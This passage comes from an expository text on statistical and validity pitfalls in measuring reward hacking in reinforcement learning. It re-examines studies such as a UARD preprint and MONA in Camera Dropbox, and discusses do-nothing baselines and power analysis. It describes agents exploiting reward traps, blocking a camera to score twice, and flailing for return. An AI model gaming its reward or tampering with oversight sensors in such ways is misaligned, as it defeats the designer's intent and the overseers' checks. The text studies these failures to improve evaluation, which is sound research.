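The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If four tasks with two runs each give rescaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 50.3, the mean is 6.75, more than five times the second-highest score. The IQM is 0.6, the average of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined had outliers like this, scoring above 50 on one Atari game, *James Bond*.

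The median also resists outliers, but it discards so much information that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. The IQM averages the middle half of all the runs, so it varies less between experiments, and researchers need far fewer runs to detect a given improvement. It is meant to summarise benchmarks whose tasks differ greatly in difficulty. On a single task, it may drop the runs that went wrong, which would hide reward hacking if those are the runs that hacked.

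Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles. A profile plots, for every score τ, the fraction of runs that score above τ. With N runs on each of M tasks, one extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N) at any point. Profiles seem especially useful to researchers who count hacking runs, since they must otherwise pick a cut-off. In the trap-cell experiment, the reduction in hacking runs was 25% or 100%, depending on the cut-off. A profile of hack rates would show both results, and those for every cut-off in between, in one plot.

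The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. Computing it means comparing every run of the first with every run of the second and counting ties as half. In the trap-cell experiment, where eight of ten ordinary agents hacked in 75% of their episodes and six of ten agents with the remedy hacked in 50%, there are 100 such pairs. The agent with the remedy has the lower hack rate in 80 pairs, the ordinary agent does in 12, and the two tie in eight, so the probability of improvement is 84%. This measure does not reflect the size of an improvement, so a remedy that cut every agent's hack rate from 75% to 74% would score 100%.

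### Which published rankings changed

With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published comparisons on several benchmarks.

| Published claim | Benchmark | After accounting for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OTR beats DER | Atari 100k | DER may be the better algorithm |
| CURL beats DER | Atari 100k | DER is better when both follow the same scoring rule |
| M-IQN beats Rainbow | Atari, 200 million frames | The intervals overlap heavily |
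| C51 is much better than DQN | Atari, 200 million frames | The intervals overlap heavily when DQN uses a newer optimiser |
| UCB-DrAC beats PLR | Procgen, 16 generated games | The probability of improvement is only 40% to 50% |

Besides seeds, the scoring method also affected CURL's result, because its reported scores were the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores rose far above CURL's. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat.

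Most of these results make a ranking uncertain without reversing it. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equal, so Agarwal and colleagues also compute an interval for the difference itself. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise against significance tests, because readers may treat a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no effect. Henderson and colleagues, who were concerned about the same problem, had recommended such tests. For a reader who wants to know how much a method reduces hacking, an interval is more useful than a test because it shows the range of effect sizes consistent with the data.

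### Spread between agents and fair baselines

A narrow confidence interval can hide large differences between agents, so *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals to researchers who care about how each agent behaves. A tolerance interval is a range that contains, with a stated confidence, a stated share (such as 90%) of all the agents an algorithm would produce. It starts from the observed percentiles and widens the range between them when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the plain range from the 5th to the 95th percentile because it is easier to read.

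*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* argues that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few. In its example, about 5% of runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. Ten runs contain no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the researcher then overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. Several kinds of 95% interval computed from ten good runs missed the true mean. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 gave an accurate mean.

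The guide also recommends comparing two algorithms seed by seed, with a paired test, as Opryshko and colleagues did in Absent Supervisor. If a seed gives both agents a difficult starting position, taking the difference between their results removes that shared disadvantage. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) follows this approach with 50 seeds shared by all its variants. Pairing helps only to the extent that a shared seed affects both agents similarly. The weak correlation that Agarwal and colleagues found for DER suggests that pairing may not help much on graphics processors.

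Fair comparison also requires a well-tuned baseline. Researchers spend months on their own algorithm and often take the baseline's settings from another task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a DQN baseline that had looked poor improved greatly when it was retuned for a lunar-landing game. The choice of code matters too. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings in three published codebases and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A reduction in hacking is measured against a baseline, so it could come as much from the baseline's code as from the remedy. Running more seeds would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the comparison.

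### What papers report now

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that papers commonly used three to ten runs, and that five or fewer had become common after researchers moved to Atari games. They looked at well-known papers picked to represent each period, so their count shows a trend but not an exact rate. They saw some pressure for change from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, whose checklist asked authors whether they reported error bars.

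Evidence on current practice is less complete. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) describes evaluation with few seeds as common, but gives no count. Some papers do better. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses between 8 and 24 seeds and prints confidence intervals in all its main tables, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 seeds, well above the older norm. These papers show that careful reporting is feasible, but they are not a representative sample of the field, so they can't show how common it has become.

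### The reply that runs are expensive and large effects are obvious

Many researchers accept the statistical argument but object to the amount of computation it requires. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their case study took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. *Position* estimates that reliable intervals require 20 to 50 times more computation than its experiments would otherwise need.

The first few extra runs reduce uncertainty the most. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over tasks. Beyond five, each new seed took as much compute as the first but narrowed the interval little on most tasks. But *CRAX* also warns that a task's results can seem stable after a few seeds when they aren't, and its main results use ten.

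Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, calculates from its own run-to-run variance that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method, and a gain of 5 points about 16. The number of seeds needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a gain of 10 points would need about four.

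This is a good reply for planted exploits, where the base learner often hacks in every run. Suppose all five baseline agents hack and all five agents with the remedy do not. Only one of the 126 ways to split ten agents into two groups of five separates the hackers from the rest, so chance would produce this result less than 1% of the time. Five runs can therefore show that a remedy does something, but they give only a rough estimate of how well it works. When none of five agents hacks, the Wilson interval, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, runs from 0% to 43%, so a paper could report a "100% reduction" for a remedy that fails in two runs out of five.

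The objection that more seeds take too much compute is also much weaker in small environments. If each run took as long as in the main MCVL experiments, 50 seeds per task would take about 100 days of GPU time, a small fraction of what Rainbow's original Atari evaluation took.

### When the outcome is misbehaviour

The studies behind these recommendations measured task scores. The same causes of variation should apply to reward hacking, since an agent finds exploits through the same exploration and learning, but how much hack rates vary between runs has to be measured separately.

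A designer who trains one agent and deploys it gets one draw from the distribution of possible runs, so the probability that a new run hacks matters more than the mean hack rate. If one run in 20 still hacks after a remedy, ten test runs will show no hacking about 60% of the time, just as ten runs of DQN on PuddleWorld would usually include none of the failures.

The bootstrap understates uncertainty when no agent hacks. If none of ten agents hacks, every resample also contains no hacking, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for the same ten runs reaches 28%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports a yes-or-no outcome properly, though that outcome is whether an agent reaches the second phase of a task, not whether it hacks. It gives Wilson intervals for the probability that a new training seed will succeed, and even when none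 of its 50 seeds does, the interval extends to 7.1%.

Relative reductions are even less certain, because the baseline also varies. For the 25% reduction in hacking runs in the trap-cell experiment, a standard approximate 95% interval extends from a 59% reduction to a 36% increase.

Task scores also hide one kind of failure that hack rates are meant to detect. An unlucky run usually has a low score, but a hacking run may have the highest proxy return, and then the interval around the mean return reflects how well the hack worked. Henderson and colleagues found something close to this in Swimmer, a simulated swimming task where an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim. The learning curve rises as it would for a successful swimmer, and they discovered the problem by watching videos of the trained agent.

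## The case that a significant result can still measure the wrong thing

Even if Henderson and colleagues had trained a thousand simulated swimmers, curling up and flailing would still have raised the average learning curve. Extra runs can't show whether a measure is valid, meaning that it tracks the behaviour the experimenter cares about. Researchers who put validity first want to know this before they look at a p-value.

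*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% on a test for AI agents doesn't show that the agent has 82% of the intended ability, because someone must first check that the scoring rule captures that ability. Several widely used tests apply a fixed rule, which makes the scoring perfectly repeatable, but the rule may still be the wrong one. A program that counts how often an agent enters a trap cell applies this kind of rule.

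### Rankings that change with the benchmark

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested validity in MuJoCo using Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling over. Researchers use two versions, one from the Gym library and one from the DeepMind Control Suite. With 30 seeds, the standard algorithm SAC solved the Gym version but did poorly on the Control Suite version. Two algorithms that learn a model of their environment, MBPO and ALM, did at least as well as SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite.

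Gym's Hopper ends the episode when the robot falls, while the Control Suite's version leaves it on the ground earning no reward. When Voelcker and colleagues removed the early ending from Gym, MBPO got worse but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, so this difference explains only part of the result. The Control Suite robot also has an extra joint and a different reward formula, so the rankings may differ because the tasks do. But researchers usually present Hopper results as evidence about controlling legged robots, not about one reward formula, and the two versions give conflicting evidence on that question however many seeds each experiment uses.

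Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found the same problem on Atari games. He compared DQN with Rainbow using the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap, and the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. By default, two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others don't, and this setting can greatly affect scores. A bootstrap interval over seeds doesn't account for the choice of games or for this setting.

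According to *Position*, the main limitation of benchmarks is that they show which algorithm did better but not why. In its survey of 144 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared performance on benchmarks and only 51 ran an experiment on how a method works. As an example of such an experiment, *Position* tests exploration methods in a gridworld with four rooms, measuring both the usual return and how far each agent's value estimates are from the optimal values across the whole board. Methods that restart the agent in rarely visited cells improved its policy over more of the board, but no method came close to the optimal values. The return from the starting cell alone would not have revealed this.

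A fall in trap visits also needs explaining, because the agent may have learned to avoid the trap or may simply have learned very little.

### How Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting works

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a preprint by Disha Singha that has not been peer reviewed, meets most of the statistical critics' formal requirements. It uses ten runs per experiment and t-tests against every competing method in its main comparison, with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter significance threshold for papers that run several tests). All the p-values are below 0.001. The main result is a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, from 4,289.5 trap visits with the standard algorithm DQN to 274 with the new method, UARD.

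The main comparison uses a 10 by 10 grid. The agent starts in one corner, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner earns 10 points and ends the episode. Each visit to one of three trap cells earns 4 points, and any other step loses 0.1. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal, but the agent can earn far more by stepping on and off a trap until time runs out.

UARD is meant to make the agent sceptical of rewards it has reason to doubt. It chooses each action as follows:

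1. Five separate estimators, which start from different random values, predict the total future reward for the action. Their average is μ and their standard deviation is σ_m.
2. Three simulated human annotators each give a noisy rating of the action's reward. The standard deviation of the ratings is σ_h.
3. The algorithm computes a discounted score, J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).
4. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent takes the action with the highest J.

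With the settings in the main experiments (λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5), the formula simplifies to μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h). Suppose a move towards a trap has an average predicted value of 12 and uncertainties that add up to 2, while a move towards the goal has an average predicted value of 6 and uncertainties that add up to 0.2. The trap move scores 12/3 = 4 and the goal move scores 6/1.2 = 5, so the agent heads for the goal.

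The formula works as intended only when values are positive, as Singha's proofs assume. Division moves a negative value closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. An action worth −1.5 with a total uncertainty of 1 scores −0.75 and beats an action worth −1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, which scores −0.91. Values this low can occur on these boards, because a penalty of −0.1 per step can add up to as much as −2 at the paper's discount factor of 0.95.

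Singha also proves that learning converges, but for a somewhat different algorithm. The proof discounts only the immediate reward, whereas the scoring formula discounts the whole predicted value.

### What the rewards imply about the agents' behaviour

DQN earned an average of 165.87 points per episode and UARD earned 1.23. Singha explains that UARD's low reward is intentional, because the agent avoids the high-reward traps. This accounts for most of the gap, but not for a score as low as 1.23. An agent that avoided the traps and walked straight to the goal would earn 8.3 points, losing 0.1 on each of the first 17 steps and gaining 10 on the final one.

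The published averages show fairly clearly what happened instead. For all five algorithms in the comparison, the mean reward equals

4.1 × (trap visits per episode) − 10.

DQN made 42.895 visits per episode, and 4.1 × 42.895 − 10 = 165.87. UARD made 2.74, and 4.1 × 2.74 − 10 = 1.23. The reported standard deviations fit the same formula. Agents would produce exactly these numbers if every episode lasted 100 steps at −0.1 each, with each trap visit adding 4 points instead of subtracting 0.1. The paper gives a limit of 80 steps for this board, so its description and data disagree on episode length. The formula does not include the 10 points for reaching the goal, so apparently no agent, including UARD, reached it in the last 100 episodes of training.

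An agent that stood still in its starting corner would have made no trap visits, a 100% reduction. Its result would also have been more statistically significant than UARD's. A t-test against DQN, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, gives t ≈ 250 for the motionless agent and t ≈ 223 for UARD.

An agent that wandered aimlessly would also show a large reduction. If it spread its steps evenly over the 100 cells, it would land on the three traps about 300 times in 100 episodes, which is a reduction of 93.0% and close to UARD's 274 visits. This is only a rough comparison, because random movement from a corner would not be so even.

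### Numbers that do not fit together

Singha reports true returns for a smaller experiment, apparently on a 6 by 6 board with one trap and a limit of 40 steps. UARD's average true return there was −4.0, the score of an agent that takes 40 steps at −0.1 each and reaches neither the goal nor the trap. But its observed return was 9.1, which an agent would earn by walking straight to the opposite corner, with nine steps at −0.1 each and a tenth step that pays 10.

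The observed and true returns reported for UARD can't describe the same episodes if the true reward also values the goal. The two rewards are supposed to differ at the trap, and UARD's reported average is about zero trap visits, so the two returns should be nearly equal. The true return may leave out the 10 points for the goal, but an agent that took the shortest route would then score about −1, still well above the reported −4.0.

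Several other figures are inconsistent with each other:

| Quantity | Reported value | Value from the paper's other figures |
|---|---|---|
| UARD's gap between observed and true return | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| Reduction in that gap | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| UARD's trap visits, 10 by 10 board, last 100 episodes | 10 | 274 |
| Baseline's trap visits, same board and period | 141 | 4,289.5 |
| t-statistic for trap visits, small board | 29.15 | About 22.0 |

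Singha defines the gap as the absolute difference between the two returns, which is |9.1 − (−4.0)| = 13.1. Computing the gap for each run and then averaging can't explain the lower figure, because the average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the averages.

The two sets of trap counts for the larger board come from different comparisons in the paper, and the baselines may be different algorithms. But UARD is the same method in both, and its count in one is about 27 times its count in the other. Inconsistent units may explain part of this gap. The paper lists 16.2 baseline visits on the small board as a total for 100 episodes, but elsewhere describes about 16 visits per episode. The per-episode figure fits the baseline's observed return of 57.8, which takes about 15 visits in a 40-step episode. However, the 141 visits in the same list can't be per episode,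 because no agent can visit a trap 141 times in 80 steps.

The discrepancy in the t-statistic matters least. Recomputing it from means of 16.2 and 0, standard deviations of 2.1 and 1, and ten runs each gives 16.2/√((2.1² + 1²)/10) ≈ 22.0. Rounding in the published figures could raise this to about 24.4, but not to the reported 29.15. All of these values give a p-value far below 0.001, so the error, if it is one, doesn't change the test's conclusion. A reader who checked only the statistics would correctly dismiss this discrepancy but miss that the agent seems never to have reached the goal.

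### Where the uncertainty comes from

UARD can work only if uncertainty is highest where the reward is wrong. Singha states this assumption, but the simulated annotators in the experiments satisfy it by design. According to the paper's appendix, each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first annotator and 0.3 for the second. For the third, it is 0.2 on ordinary cells and 1.0 on traps.

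The three annotators therefore typically disagree by about 0.22 on ordinary cells and 0.61 on traps, nearly three times as much. UARD can use this noise to identify the traps, but the rival algorithms in the main comparison never receive this information. The Safe variants of its gridworlds gave MCVL similar help.

Real annotators may agree and still be wrong. If three people looked at the floor that Osei's robot had covered with a rug, all three might call it clean. Their disagreement would be close to zero, so UARD would barely discount the reward. Singha acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that UARD would preserve any consistent bias in the feedback. The paper also lists the simulated annotators as a limitation and calls for tests with real people, whose judgement changes with fatigue and bias.

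The marked traps probably explain only part of the reduction. Singha also tested versions of UARD with parts removed. The baseline made 16.2 trap visits, and the count fell to 9 when UARD used only the annotators' disagreement and to 4 when it used only the disagreement among its five estimators. The estimators had no marks to guide them, so much of the reduction seems to have another cause. This comparison reports only trap visits, so it can't show whether the agent learned to avoid the traps or simply learned very little.

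In an experiment of the kind *Position* recommends, the experimenter could make the third annotator equally noisy everywhere, or noisiest at the goal. If UARD then avoided the goal as readily as it had avoided the traps, it would be responding to noise in general. The experiment would be UARD's equivalent of MCVL's No-Hack control.

### High returns as evidence of hacking

In the MuJoCo experiments, Singha infers hacking from the return itself. On Walker2d, the standard algorithms PPO and SAC reached returns of about 350, while UARD stayed near the cut-off of 110. Singha reads the higher returns as a sign that agents were exploiting the simulated physics, for instance by vibrating their joints.

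The ordinary rewards for these tasks suggest another explanation. Voelcker and colleagues describe Gym's Hopper reward as a bonus for staying roughly upright plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Walker2d uses the same scheme. With Gym's default settings, the upright bonus is 1 point per step and an episode can last 1,000 steps, so a walker that stood still for the whole episode would earn about 1,000 points. A walker that moves forward passes 110 points within about 110 steps, less than a second of simulated time, so one whose return ends there has probably fallen over.

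On this scale, an agent with 350 points may just stay upright longer. An agent that walked properly for the whole episode would have a far higher return, and the cut-off would make it look like the worst hacker. This argument fails if Singha rescaled the default rewards.

Singha offers some independent support for the cut-off, from reference policies trained with an acceleration penalty and a manual inspection to confirm that policies above the cut-off moved steadily. But a strong penalty can stop a robot from learning to walk, so the reference policies' low return may reflect poor walking. Singha also attributes the Walker2d cut-off to a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, but OpenAI released Gym in 2016, so the survey can't have set a cut-off for this version of the task. A direct measure of the suspected behaviour, such as how often the joints reverse direction each second, would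 be much more convincing than the return.

### Inconsistency and refutation

These discrepancies don't show that UARD fails. A paper can mix up units, combine results from different versions of an experiment or print a wrong number and still describe a method that works. UARD visits traps less often than the baseline in every comparison in the preprint, and the tests leave little doubt that the difference is real.

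There is also some evidence that UARD learned the task in at least one setting. Singha describes a learning curve that rises sharply around episode 400, when the five estimators begin to agree and the agent heads for the goal. Singha calls the period before this, when the agent distrusts all rewards until it has enough evidence, a "verification delay". The observed return of 9.1 fits this account, but the true return, which the appendix describes as settling at about −4.0 after roughly 200 episodes, does not. The account is also hard to reconcile with the results on the 10 by 10 board, where the rewards imply that UARD never reached the goal even in the last 100 of 500 episodes.

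The preprint therefore supports a narrow claim, that agents trained with UARD entered traps less often. It doesn't establish that they hacked less while still doing what the designer wanted. Run-by-run records of how often each agent reached the goal would probably show whether they did. One advantage of gridworlds is that they are simple enough for readers to find this problem, since nobody could reconstruct an agent's behaviour from two averages in a complicated environment.

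### Under-optimisation in Camera Dropbox

UARD's results on the larger board look like under-optimisation. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports a clearer case of this and identifies the problem himself. MONA is a training method that limits how far ahead an agent plans and has an overseer with more foresight approve its actions.

Camera Dropbox is a simple model of sensor tampering in a 4-by-4 gridworld, with a limit of 50 steps. The agent should deliver a box while a camera watches, but it can push another box in front of the camera and then score twice.

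The original MONA experiments computed an exact approval signal with full knowledge of the environment. Heath replaced this signal with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimate the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the agent's reward is the first probability minus the second. This is more realistic because a real overseer would also have to learn what to approve.

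| Training | Steps | Hacked | Intended behaviour | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | About 1 million | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% | About 88% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original experiments, which Heath analysed without repeating the training. Heath does not report the failure rate in the last row, which is inferred by assuming that every episode ends in a hack, intended behaviour or failure, as the other two rows suggest.

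Learned approval and exact approval both reduced the hack rate by 100%, but the agent with learned approval did what the designer wanted in only about one episode in eight. Heath warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack", and treats the result as a test of the software rather than as evidence that learned approval is safe.

The difference in training is very large. If every episode used all 50 steps, 1,536 training steps would be only about 31 episodes. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes a longer sequence of moves than delivering one box, so an agent early in training would probably discover the intended behaviour first. Even the 11.9% of successful episodes are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would start hacking with more practice. Heath's longest runs had 3,072 steps, and he notes that longer training might produce either competent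 behaviour or a return of hacking.

The obvious control is an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking couldn't be credited to learned approval. Heath's main comparison instead uses an ordinary agent trained for about 650 times as long.

A second possible explanation, which Heath also raises, is that the classifiers' signal is too noisy for the agent to learn any coherent behaviour, good or bad. Longer training would not necessarily rule this out. Most of his configurations also have only one seed. If the single best run counts as one run without hacking, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of hacking runs extends from 0% to 79%.

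### The do-nothing baseline

Tests of language-model agents can also give credit for doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) submitted an empty record of actions to the retail part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The empty record passed 5 of the 115 tasks, because the correct outcome in those cases was to change nothing and report nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returns nothing passes a task meant to test whether it can interpret ticket rules. When the score counts bad behaviour, an agent that does nothing may even get a perfect score.

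Papers should report three other results alongside a hack rate. The first is the true return, which shows whether the remedy helped the designer. The second is task completion, the share of episodes in which the agent finishes the job. It is easier to interpret than the true return, which can be low because an agent hacked, failed or worked slowly. The third is the score of a do-nothing agent on all the same measures, which shows how much of the reduction an agent can achieve without learning.

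Adding two reference agents to UARD's main comparison shows how much this changes. The last two rows follow from the reward values, assuming 100-step episodes:

| Agent | Trap visits in 100 episodes | Reduction against DQN | Mean observed reward | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,289.5 | – | 165.87 | Apparently never |
| UARD | 274 | 93.6% | 1.23 | Apparently never |
| Stands still | 0 | 100% | −10 | Never |
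| Walks straight to the goal | 0 | 100% | 8.3 | Always |

The motionless agent and the ideal one have the same number of trap visits, but they differ in task completion and in true return, which is 8.3 for the ideal agent and −10 for the motionless one. The published comparison doesn't include UARD's true return, but if UARD spent 100 steps without reaching the goal and the traps are worth nothing to the designer, its true return can't be higher than the motionless agent's. On the small board, the reported true return of −4.0 also equals the score for doing nothing.

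A remedy should therefore have both a lower hack rate than the unprotected agent and a higher true return than the do-nothing agent. Both conditions are necessary because the do-nothing agent meets the first, and an agent that hacks only occasionally can meet the second. The MCVL experiments used Frozen and the Oracle for similar comparisons.

Doing nothing is not always possible or harmless. A walking robot that applies no force falls over, and an agent in charge of watering tomatoes lets them dry out if it does nothing. In these cases an untrained agent or one that moves at random is a better reference. In Camera Dropbox, for example, a random agent's completion rate would show whether 11.9% reflects any learning.

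A harder problem is that all of this requires a measure of success that the remedy can't distort. In a gridworld the experimenter can write one. On Walker2d, Singha had to substitute a cut-off that may penalise good walking. When no true reward is available, researchers can still watch a random sample of episodes without knowing which algorithm produced them and record whether the agent did the task. Watching episodes is slow and people will sometimes disagree, but watching videos revealed the flailing swimmer.

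## How many runs are needed, and what counts as one observation

Researchers with a valid measure of hacking still have to decide how many agents to train. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a number but suggested that power analysis might give a general idea of how many are needed. *How Many Random Seeds?* took up that suggestion a year later.

### Power analysis

A significance test can indicate a difference between two algorithms that are equally good (a false positive) or miss a real difference (a false negative). Researchers set the false positive rate by choosing a significance level, usually 5%. The false negative rate depends on the size of the real difference, the spread between runs and the number of runs. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers use power analysis to calculate how many runs they need for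 the desired power, usually 80%.

Take two groups of n runs each, with a standard deviation of s between runs, and let D be the smallest difference worth detecting. The difference between the two group means has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it exceeds z_a = 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be z_b = 0.84 standard errors above it. So D = (z_a + z_b) · s√(2/n), which rearranges to

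n ≈ 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / D².

With these values, 2(z_a + z_b)² is about 15.7, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per group. A difference of two standard deviations takes about 4, and half a standard deviation takes about 63. The formula treats s as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which raises the 16 to 17 and the 4 to 6.

Experiments with few runs have little statistical power. With ten runs per group, a t-test has a 56% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. The chance falls to 29% with five runs per group and about 16% with three. A paper that finds "no significant loss of performance" with three runs per group has therefore shown very little about how much its remedy reduces performance.

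*How Many Random Seeds?* uses HalfCheetah to compare two versions of the algorithm DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.1. A power calculation estimated the chance of missing a difference this large at 51% with five runs per version and 19% with ten. When the comparison was then made with ten runs per version, the difference was significant.

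These percentages are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the second version is better, but the p-value of 0.1 fits a two-sided test. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten. It would need 13 runs per group for 80% power.

In the formula, s must be the spread between independently trained agents. *What Broke & Why* lists smaller quantities that researchers may mistake for it, such as the variation between saved versions of one agent during a single run. The book also describes s as reducible. In one comparison, a model in a compressed 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as the standard version. Since n depends on s², the number of seeds needed fell about ninefold, from 56 to six or seven. Testing each agent on more episodes also lowers s, but only the part that comes from imprecise testing.

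### What goes wrong with few runs

Another example in *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, all using the same algorithm with the same settings. One group still outperformed the other. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

When two groups of runs come from the same algorithm, a test at the 5% significance level should report a difference, a false positive, in about one comparison in 20. To check this, the experimenters took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and counted how often each test found a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time. Welch's test gave them slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores seemed to form two clusters. The experimenters therefore recommend Welch's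 test over the bootstrap, a significance level stricter than 5%, and at least 20 runs for any bootstrap test.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for three to ten runs, but their recommendation depends on pooling many tasks. Studies of reward hacking often report each environment separately, so the stricter advice applies to them.

Power analysis can be unreliable because the researcher must estimate s from a pilot study. With five pilot runs, the estimate is about 6% too low on average, and a moderately unlucky pilot can make it 40% too low. In the paper's example, a researcher who underestimates s in this way would plan seven runs per group when 17 were needed, and would then detect the difference only about half the time. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many complete studies of reward hacking use, and then more runs in the main study than the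 formula gives.

The safe-reinforcement-learning benchmark *CRAX* shows how a small pilot can understate the variation between runs. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30% of the mean to either side after 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. An agent that occasionally hacks would cause the same problem.

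### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer runs by comparing agents in pairs that share a seed. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for researchers in engineering and computer science, gives the formula

n ≈ (z_a + z_b)² s_d² / D² ≈ 8 s_d² / D²,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of pairs.

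The saving depends on r, the correlation between the scores of two agents that share a seed. If both groups have standard deviation s, then s_d² = 2s²(1 − r), so the number of runs per group is 1 − r times the unpaired number. For a difference of one standard deviation, pairing reduces 16 runs per group to about 8 if r is 0.5 and saves nothing if r is zero. (One of Krishnamachari's captions says that nearly 80 pairs can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but his own formula gives about 200.)

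To make r as high as possible, Krishnamachari advises generating the outside events once for each seed and replaying them for both methods. In Absent Supervisor, the gridworld where a supervisor is present in half the episodes, the experimenter would make one list of supervised episodes and use it for both agents. Each agent would take its exploratory moves from a separate stream of random numbers. Giving both agents the same seed isn't enough, because they use random numbers at different rates, so the supervisor would soon be present in different episodes for each agent.

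Even with identical events, the agents learn different things and visit different cells, so r may stay low, as it did in Agarwal and colleagues' repeated Atari runs. A pilot study can show whether pairing is worthwhile.

For paired data, Krishnamachari recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test by default, because it uses the ranks of the differences and so doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. But with five pairs, this test can't reach the 5% level, because the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 even if the remedy does better in all five. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031.

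### Hacking as an all-or-nothing outcome

For many planted exploits, the agent ends a training run either using the exploit in nearly every episode or almost never using it. It is then natural to count the runs that end in hacking under each condition, such as eight out of ten for the baseline and four out of ten for the remedy.

Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's exact test for small counts like these. Given the total number of hacking runs, the test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. Suppose all three baseline runs hack and none of the three runs with the remedy does. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hack. One puts all three in the baseline group and another puts all three in the remedy group, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. No split is more uneven, so three runs per group can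 never give a significant result at the 5% level.

| Hacking runs, baseline | Hacking runs, remedy | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 0.029 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0.008 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 75% | 0.023 |

With ten runs per group, a drop from eight hacking runs without a remedy to four with it could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 80% and 40%, the experimenter would need about 27 runs per group for an 80% chance of a significant result.

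The first three rows all show a 100% reduction, but none of them shows that the remedy prevents hacking. If a new run hacks with probability q, the probability that n independent runs all avoid hacking is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

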